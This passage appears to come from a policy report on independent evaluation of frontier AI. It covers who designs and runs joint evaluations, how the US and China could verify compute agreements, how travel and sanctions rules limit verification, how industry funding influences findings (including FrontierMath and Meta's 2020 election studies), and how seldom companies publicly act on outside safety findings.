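- Independence: whether evaluators can choose what to test, run it, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval.

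Design includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and supplying tasks within rules that someone else has set. Kenya supplied tasks but did not set the rules. The framework names four arrangements by who holds each part of power.

| | Evaluator has at least some control of resources | Others control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator leads the design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
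| Others lead the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Adan and colleagues coded the role each institute played in each exercise. They coded 29 roles for the ten institutes across three exercises, rather than 30, because the US did not take part in the last one.

| Role | Nov 2024 | Feb 2025 | July 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
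| Ran models without leading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Contributed, with no recorded model run | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Undocumented | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Every lead institute also ran models. Kenya and Canada are not recorded as running models in any exercise, although both translated, annotated and analysed results. Kenya's part in the design grew between February and July. Four institutes contributed substantially to the July design without leading, and Kenya's was the only one of them that did not run models. Canada is a rich country, so national income alone does not explain which institutes ran models.

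The group also examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. It classed four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. In one study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, while researchers in Spain designed the test and analysed the results. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware was not what excluded the hospitals from the design and analysis. The Masakhane research community designed its own test, Uhura, in six African languages, but accessed commercial models through the companies' own services, partly with free credits from OpenAI.

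Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for about 20 hours of computing with a foundation grant, and a South African university team used its own machines and paid cloud services. When African researchers led the design but others controlled the resources, independence was at most partial.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less surprising than it sounds, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. They also had to use judgement when coding resources. Under the paper's rule, grants count as the evaluator's resources and company credits count as partial control. But the paper codes IrokoBench, a language benchmark supported by both, as externally controlled. Following the rule would move it from the dependent innovation category to constrained independence, though its independence would still be partial.

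All the evidence on the exercises comes from published documents. Lead institutes may describe their own work more fully than other members', and members may have run models that the documents don't mention. Nearly a quarter of the 29 roles are blank because the pilot report named only its leads. The documents also don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to specialise in languages. The exercises don't independently confirm the African findings, because two of the twelve African projects are Kenya's parts in those same exercises.

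The exercises also differed in what an outsider would need to repeat them. Both models in the February language tests had downloadable weights, and Singapore put the prompts and scoring on a public platform. Kenya could have repeated that test without asking anyone, if it had the computing power. The report on the July exercise named none of the models, and at least two were closed, so an outside university cannot repeat it even with enough computing power.

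Adan and colleagues want each participant in future exercises to lead and score at least one group of tasks, and to have its own access to models and computing. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the materials they helped make. This would cost more than letting one institute run everything, but several teams could then notice one another's errors, as the three teams did in the pilot. By October 2026 the group had found no fourth exercise in which the Network might have tried this.

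## Does verification suffer when researchers cannot cross borders?

The Zurich group could test K2 Think without going to Abu Dhabi, and Szeider could examine OpenAI's proof from Vienna, because the developers had published the model and the proof.

A researcher abroad can test a closed model through its public interface, but only in countries where the company offers access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve mainland China, so a researcher at a Beijing university cannot ordinarily check their claims this way. An American researcher, however, can download many of the leading Chinese models. Other checks may require someone to be there in person.

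| Check | What an outsider needs | Is a visit necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a published test on an open model | Weights, prompts and grading code | No |
| Probing a closed model | An account | No, if the company serves the country |
| Reading unredacted evidence | Permission, and perhaps a secure room that the documents cannot leave | Often |
| Counting the chips in a data centre | Entry to the site, or monitoring equipment that both sides trust | Yes, until such equipment exists |
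| Learning an unwritten method | Time with the people who use it | Sometimes |

The last row is the hardest to judge. In a 2001 study, the sociologist Harry Collins described how physicists in Moscow had measured how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating. It took about 20 years for anyone in the West to repeat their result. Collins attributed part of the delay to skills that the Russian papers had not conveyed, and stressed the importance of personal contact. AI testers can write down more of what they do, since a log can record every prompt and reply. The International Network's teams used such records to help trace Singapore's faulty score.

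### The seismic stations of 1986

In 1986, American academics went to the Soviet Union to collect evidence they could not get from abroad. On 9 July, a team from the University of California, San Diego, the University of Nevada, Reno, and the University of Colorado, Boulder set up the first of three seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site in eastern Kazakhstan. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) is the team's own account.

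One of the disputes behind the project was about the size of Soviet explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size, or yield, from its seismic magnitude with a formula of this kind:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend on the local rock. American seismologists could work out *a* and *b* for Nevada, where their government tested its weapons. But earlier studies had suggested that seismic waves lose less energy under Kazakhstan, so the same explosion would produce a higher magnitude there. Suppose that *b* is 0.75 in both places and *a* is 0.3 higher in Kazakhstan. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test there would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75),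 or about 2.5, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250.

To find the right formula, seismologists needed to know how waves travel through the region. According to a National Science Foundation grant abstract on Grantome, all the earlier regional data had come from stations in Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the waves had crossed tectonically active areas on the way. The new stations recorded waves close to the test site. They also measured background ground noise, which limits how small an explosion a station can detect. The team drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to see how much quieter it was below the surface. On 21 July, one station recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away, with a clear signal at frequencies up to at least 30 hertz.

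These measurements could narrow the disagreement about the formula, though they could not show by themselves whether a past test had broken the limit. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, hoped the project would also show that monitoring stations for a test ban were possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

The NRDC had negotiated the agreement directly with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, so the two governments did not have to sign a treaty first. American foundations paid most of the American costs. In return, the team planned three matching stations around the Nevada test site, and Soviet and American staff would run the stations together. It also helped that the Soviet Union had suspended its own tests and so had no explosions to hide from the new instruments.

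Travel mattered most at the beginning. The Americans took part in the surveys of possible sites and built the system that recorded the data, so they did not have to rely on equipment they had never seen. After that, Soviet staff would live at the Kazakh stations, Americans would visit occasionally, and a computer link would carry some of the data between Moscow and California. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments went further, and each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

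Letters could sometimes partly replace visits. In 1991, American seismologists wanted to use old recordings from Borovoye, another station in Kazakhstan, but needed to know exactly how its instruments had responded to ground movement. They wrote to the operators and received a detailed reply within weeks, but still arranged to visit that summer.

### From a promise to a checkable claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation of this sort to consider how China and the United States could check each other's commitments on AI. American, Chinese and European researchers published the paper on 24 November. It examines how broad goals for governing AI can become concrete, checkable claims.

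A promise not to develop dangerous AI is too vague to check until the parties agree what counts as dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on the computing in a model's main training run. The report treats this limit as a substitute for a better rule, such as requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule.

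Countries can turn a computing limit into claims about buildings and chips. Suppose two countries agree to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit (10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds). The countries could therefore promise to declare every site of at least that size and to keep records of how each one uses its chips.

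The records are easier to check than the list of sites, because an inspection can reveal a secret data centre but cannot prove that there are none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 H100-equivalent chips as the size of facility that outsiders could detect, but says that the number comes from a single analysis and that nobody has studied deliberate concealment enough. A country could also spread its chips across many smaller sites.

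Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches to checking such claims. They judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and consultation with governments and companies.

Oversight depends on people, such as inspectors who visit a data centre or auditors who examine its records. This approach has a long history in other fields, including arms control, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. But inspectors need the host's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that require the suspected country's approval from those that need little or no access, such as satellite images. Satellite images may reveal a large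 building, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

Checking claims with zero-knowledge proofs would require less travel, because a company could send the proofs from its own computers. But a proof about a declared model would give researchers no information about one that the company had kept secret.

The third approach builds the checks into chips, data centres or networks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes several proposals, including secure enclaves, components that monitor memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures. Its own method would record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring either country to trust the other's processors. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing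 data centres. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has had little testing against someone determined to cheat. Engineers from both countries would presumably want to inspect it before relying on it, as the seismologists did with theirs.

Better equipment would not remove the political obstacles. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before technical limits do. It does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China lacks an institution with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI, and ministries, the security services, the army and a network of research institutes share responsibility. The Asia Society suggests that expert bodies could set up technical channels for evaluation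 alongside the diplomatic ones.

Chinese and American academics already have some contacts to build on. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the Tsinghua report *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). Each side has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

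AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that helps inform official talks. Its members want both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with nuclear command, which could leave them minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September, American and Chinese officials agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

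Even with a notification system, each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's reports. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes a verification exchange between experts and recommends starting the technical work before an agreement looks likely. Nuclear negotiators spent years on definitions and procedures, so the Tsinghua and Brookings reports on terminology may be more useful than they seem.

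### China's limits on travel

Chinese AI specialists may need permission to attend such meetings. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, cites a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, must get official approval before they go abroad. Some executives' spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips. Similar limits already applied to some top academics and to scientists in sensitive fields. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described an approval requirement, not a complete ban.

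A separate Chinese regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. According to Xinhua's official announcement, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), it aims to protect travellers' rights and safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests. The regulation allows officials to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken rules on exporting technology and may have endangered the country's industrial or technological security.

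Specialists disagree about how far this power extends. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, finds no new general requirement for exit approval, so the approvals that Bloomberg reported seem to rest on other rules or instructions. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, reads the regulation more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds even when nobody has broken a specific export rule. As an example, it cites reports that China stopped the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving in March, during Meta's attempt to buy the firm.

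Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses the travel curbs only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). According to Zhou's *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026), foreigners can also be banned from entering for one to five years if they give false information in a visa application or appear on certain Chinese sanctions lists. An American evaluator banned for being on such a list could not inspect anything in China, even if the host laboratory wanted the inspection.

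### American rules and the NeurIPS dispute

The United States has its own restrictions. Presidential Proclamation 10043, issued in 2020, barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had certain links to institutions supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. A September 2025 proclamation required employers, initially for twelve months, to pay $100,000 with many new petitions for H-1B work visas. This affects a university's ability to hire a foreign evaluator more than its ability to host one for a week, because short visits usually require a different visa.

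Research-security rules apply after a researcher has arrived. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it, so a visitor may need more than a visa to examine a system.

Sanctions can obstruct verification even when researchers do not travel. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS conference published a handbook stating that it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing institutions under US sanctions. The policy appeared to exclude companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban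 on papers* reports that the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott that Friday.

The organisers reversed the policy within four days. NeurIPS apologised, explaining that it had linked to a US government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the corrected policy applies only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. But some of the damage remained in April. Two Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and some Chinese scientists had refused invitations to help oversee the reviews. NeurIPS may therefore have lost reviewers who could have worked from home, when the pool was already small.

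### Does travel make verification better?

Nobody appears to have measured whether evaluators find more errors, or reach more accurate conclusions, when they can travel. Studies of travel and science usually count collaborations or publications instead. The economists Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé used a low-cost airline's new American routes as a natural experiment, and found that collaborations between scientists increased by 30% to 110% after the airline arrived. More collaboration could help people catch mistakes, but it could also make them less willing to criticise one another.

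The sapphire study and the seismic stations are closer to verification, but they are individual cases that people remember partly because the visits succeeded. Researchers could test the question more directly by asking several teams to reproduce the same AI evaluation, planting a few errors for every team to find, and choosing at random which teams spend a week with the original testers. Giving some of the other teams a week of video calls would show whether meeting in person adds anything.

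### The security case

The unwritten knowledge that makes a visit useful also makes it risky for the host. A specialist who explains how a laboratory gets the best performance from its model may also reveal how to build a better one. An inspector could learn how many chips a company has and how it connects them. The harm may be permanent, because nobody can take back stolen model weights, whereas a laboratory can usually repeat a delayed evaluation. *Verification for International AI Governance* treats this trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main difficulties in checking compliance with AI agreements.

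The seismologists had an easier problem because their instruments could help to estimate the size of an explosion but revealed little about the bomb's design. An AI evaluator with white-box access sees much of the model's design, so a government has better reasons to refuse a visit from the evaluator than the Soviet Union had to refuse a seismometer.

Those reasons apply to some trips more than others. Researchers can compare ways to grade a test in Mandarin and English without seeing a company's model weights, and they could develop much of the equipment for monitoring data centres in the open. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, and concludes that research on verification mechanisms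 and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Rivals could do some of that work in a third country to avoid each other's visa rules, though a Chinese specialist under travel restrictions would still need permission to leave.

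## Who pays for independent evaluation, and does the money affect the findings?

Independent tests cost money even when researchers can get access. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, cost $40,000. The money usually comes from foundations, governments, universities or AI companies, some of which have a stake in the results.

### Who funds the tests in system cards

In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card. The same outside evaluators often appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplied much of the funding, which was more concentrated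 than would be expected by chance.

A foundation that supports several evaluators can weaken all of them by changing its priorities. Shared funders also create political problems. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so these groups are in effect lobbying for work for their sister organisations. Leicht also argues that evaluators have an incentive to report dramatic abilities, because these attract press coverage and can make a developer's product look impressive. Money could therefore push findings towards alarm as well as reassurance.

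The study cannot show how much outside evaluation exists, because it counts only what developers choose to cite in their system cards. It would not count ETH Zurich's critique of K2 Think or the Oxford trial of medical chatbots unless a card cited them. Reuel and colleagues collected 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, which suggests that a lot of outside work appears after a model's release. The study also cannot detect tests that a developer commissioned but did not cite. If a company paid for ten tests and cited the four most favourable, the study would count four. It gives a month-long investigation the same weight as a single run of a public benchmark, and it can trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

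### Influence without instructions

A company can change a field's overall findings by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a product is harmful. Half use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and half use one that finds it in 20%. If each publishes one study, 40% of the studies will find harm. If the company gives the second group enough money to publish three studies each, the share falls to 30%, although nobody has changed a result.

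Technology companies are well placed to influence the findings of independent evaluations. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that they control the data researchers need to study their products and are also a major source of funding.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for signs of industry influence in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. Only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The companies may have drawn scientists away from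 studying their products, or they may have chosen scientists who already preferred other subjects, but the study does not establish which.

Although 49% of the papers had at least one author with a company tie, only 21% of the authors had one. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have a 51% chance of including at least one author with a tie. However, the search missed many ties. When the team checked the CVs of journal editors, it found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

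In AI research, the evidence for other kinds of influence is weaker:

- **Fear of losing access.** Longpre and colleagues' reports of researchers choosing milder attacks were informal, though companies had in fact suspended some people's accounts.
- **Selective publication.** The clearest example is the private testing on Chatbot Arena that Singh and colleagues documented. Some companies also review or approve outside evaluators' reports before publication, but there is no public count of the findings they have blocked.
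- **Career moves.** A researcher who hopes to work for a company may avoid criticising it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that employment was the rarest kind of tie, but they did not test whether the prospect of a job affected anyone's work.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, a record. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement and did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return.

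Epoch AI later described its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It had asked before announcing the benchmark, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about these terms. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

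The contract did leave Epoch AI free to test any model and publish the results. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores highest on it. OpenAI reportedly denied using the problems to guide o3's development. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but told mathematicians that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score without testing the model on the withheld set.

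A set of 50 withheld problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the other 250 problems but only 10% of the withheld ones, and the two sets are equally hard. The 15-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model solves 20% of the withheld problems, the gap is five points, which is less than its standard error of about six points and could be due to chance. OpenAI also received the text of the withheld problems, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve them.

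In April 2025, Epoch AI reported that the released version of OpenAI's o3 had scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. This shows that Epoch AI was willing to publish an unflattering score for a company that had funded it. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing and sets of problems.

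Epoch AI has since promised on its *Support Us* page to disclose all industry sponsorship and data access agreements. It also says there that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has some financial interest in the industry even when no company is paying for its research.

### Meta's election studies

Researchers can also depend on a company that does not pay them. In 2020, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election campaign. Some users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of Meta's algorithmic order, and others deactivated their accounts. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the company had not paid the outside researchers and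 that they had been fully independent.

Meta paid for the research. Some of the academics had other ties to the company, such as research grants or travel expenses, according to disclosures published by NBER, an American economics research organisation.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours observing meetings as the official observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had only "independence by permission" and that the project was not a model for others. Hendrix (2023) asked him to explain these conclusions in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

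Wagner said that the academics had the final word on design, analysis and interpretation, while Meta kept the raw data and could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds. The company would not let them create and test new versions of the feed. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

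Meta's staff also recommended finishing the four experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The experiments were the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason for this order, but as a result the first headlines suggested that Facebook had done little to polarise Americans. Wagner and *Science* both objected when Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, made claims that went beyond the papers' findings.

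In one of the four papers, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the paper had not reported 63 temporary "break-glass" changes Meta made to its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. In a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views had fallen by about 24% at around the same time.

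As a rough illustration, suppose untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed in the experiment would then contain 5.9%. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 7.8% (5.9 / 0.76). The ordinary algorithm would still reduce exposure, but by 22% instead of 41%.

This calculation assumes that the emergency changes caused the entire fall, applied throughout the experiment and affected only the algorithmic feed. Some of the changes probably ended earlier. *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson co-wrote, which describes 12 of the 63 changes. Meta withdrew several of these by early December, before the experiment ended. The two research teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

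Guess and colleagues stood by their findings and noted they had warned that a different algorithm might have produced different results. *Science* published an editorial to add a more prominent caution about the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on Slashdot.

In 2025, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, responded to another critique in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over data but rejected the charge that the project had let Meta control how it coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and criticizes the original papers for not explicitly mentioning the emergency changes.

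The academics had registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. An AI company could create the same problem by updating a model or its filters while outsiders are testing it.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for much longer. Cochrane, which is known for systematic reviews, compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an early version of the review covered 48 papers and found that sponsored studies more often favoured the product. The 2017 update, by Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

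If 60 of 100 independent studies were favourable, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of 100 sponsored studies were favourable. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still improve its chances of a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. K2 Think's developers made a similar choice when they tested a rival model at medium reasoning effort.

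The size of the company's role may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. These trials were highly cited, so their results may have been more positive than usual.

Some studies find no clear effect. A review of 67 infant-formula trials, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding and conclusions, but it included so few independent trials that it could easily have missed a real effect. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 were positive (80%), compared with seven of the 11 that had other declared funding (64%). The ratio of these two rates is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's.

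There does not seem to be a comparable review of AI evaluations, and the sample for one would also be small. A researcher would need about 130 developer-funded evaluations and 130 independent ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 76%. The 75 system cards cite only about 166 outside evaluations in total, and many come from the same few groups.

Readers take funding into account when they know about it. In a 2012 experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying each trial's quality and stated funder. Among the 269 who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The odds were also roughly three times as high for a high-quality trial as for a medium-quality one. However, the physicians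 discounted industry-funded trials to the same degree at every level of quality.

### Ways to pay for evaluation

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy because it requires no new institution, but it works only if researchers report their ties honestly and completely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the 227 social media papers that declared no competing interests had industry ties covered by the journals' disclosure rules. Disclosure also leaves the funder's influence in place, and the physicians' responses suggest that it gives readers only a crude way to correct for that influence.

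Public grants would reduce dependence on companies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund benchmarks as a public good through institutes protected by law from the developers they evaluate. Even with that protection, the institutes would depend on governments for their budgets, and governments make claims of their own. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, for example, the announcement included the Commerce Secretary's boast about American dominance.

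Companies could also pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes this because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the payments should be compulsory and that a separate administrator should choose the evaluators. It compares the current system with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

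Under their plan, evaluators would earn money for completing agreed stages of work, but no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would also rule out payment that depends on the findings.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, each of which leaves companies with some influence.

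| Arrangement | Who pays | What limits the payer's control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | The financial regulator oversees its budget | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| Fees for US drug reviews | Drug companies, by law | A government agency decides on approval | Companies still run most of the trials |
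| Health Effects Institute (air pollution) | US government and vehicle makers | Research and review committees work separately from sponsors | The institute needs both sponsors to keep paying |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, initially $130 million over six years | A trust holds the money and members' contracts | The board needs Meta to add more money |

A compulsory fund would avoid some of these weaknesses, but lawmakers would have to create it, and many of the bodies that Kalkar and colleagues describe do not exist yet or have no mandate for this work. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may benefit if governments require more evaluations. The plan may still be sound, but someone else should decide how much evaluation the fund buys.

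*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers would still pay, through a fee, but would no longer pick their own auditors. Because the fee would be opt-in, a company that expected a bad result could stay out.

The clearinghouse would also depend on the federal government, and according to the proposal itself, Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Neutral assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. If only two or three groups are qualified to test a model for biological risks, a developer will have a good idea which one will be assigned, and those groups will know they are likely to test the same developer's models again.

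## Do companies keep their commitments and act on outside findings?

An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, counts how often AI companies have publicly acted on evaluation results. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

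The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models. The team kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. The team then looked for company responses. It counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

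| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about a possible hazard | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant findings with a qualifying response | 25 | 14% of significant findings |
| Significant findings without one | 154 | 86% of significant findings |

The team also looked for effects on policy and found some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case of binding action. This is less surprising than the company figure, because governments seldom write a rule in response to a single test result.

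Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for companies to object to the standard, but it narrows the study because those frameworks focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Oxford finding that chatbots did not help people choose the right medical care would therefore probably not count.

### What a missing response can mean

It would be easy to misread the 86% as the share of warnings that companies ignored. A company may have done nothing, but it may also have fixed the problem privately, or announced a fix without mentioning who found the flaw. If *F* is the share of findings that companies fix, *P* the share of fixes they make public, and *A* the share of public fixes they attribute to the finding, then:

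share with a counted response = *F* × *P* × *A*

Very different companies could produce the study's result.

| Findings fixed | Fixes made public | Public fixes attributed | Counted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| 56% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 28% | 50% | 14% |

Companies have reasons not to disclose everything, since describing a new safeguard may help attackers get around it. Some also keep outside testers' results internal. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Google DeepMind staff rated the severity of outside testers' findings.

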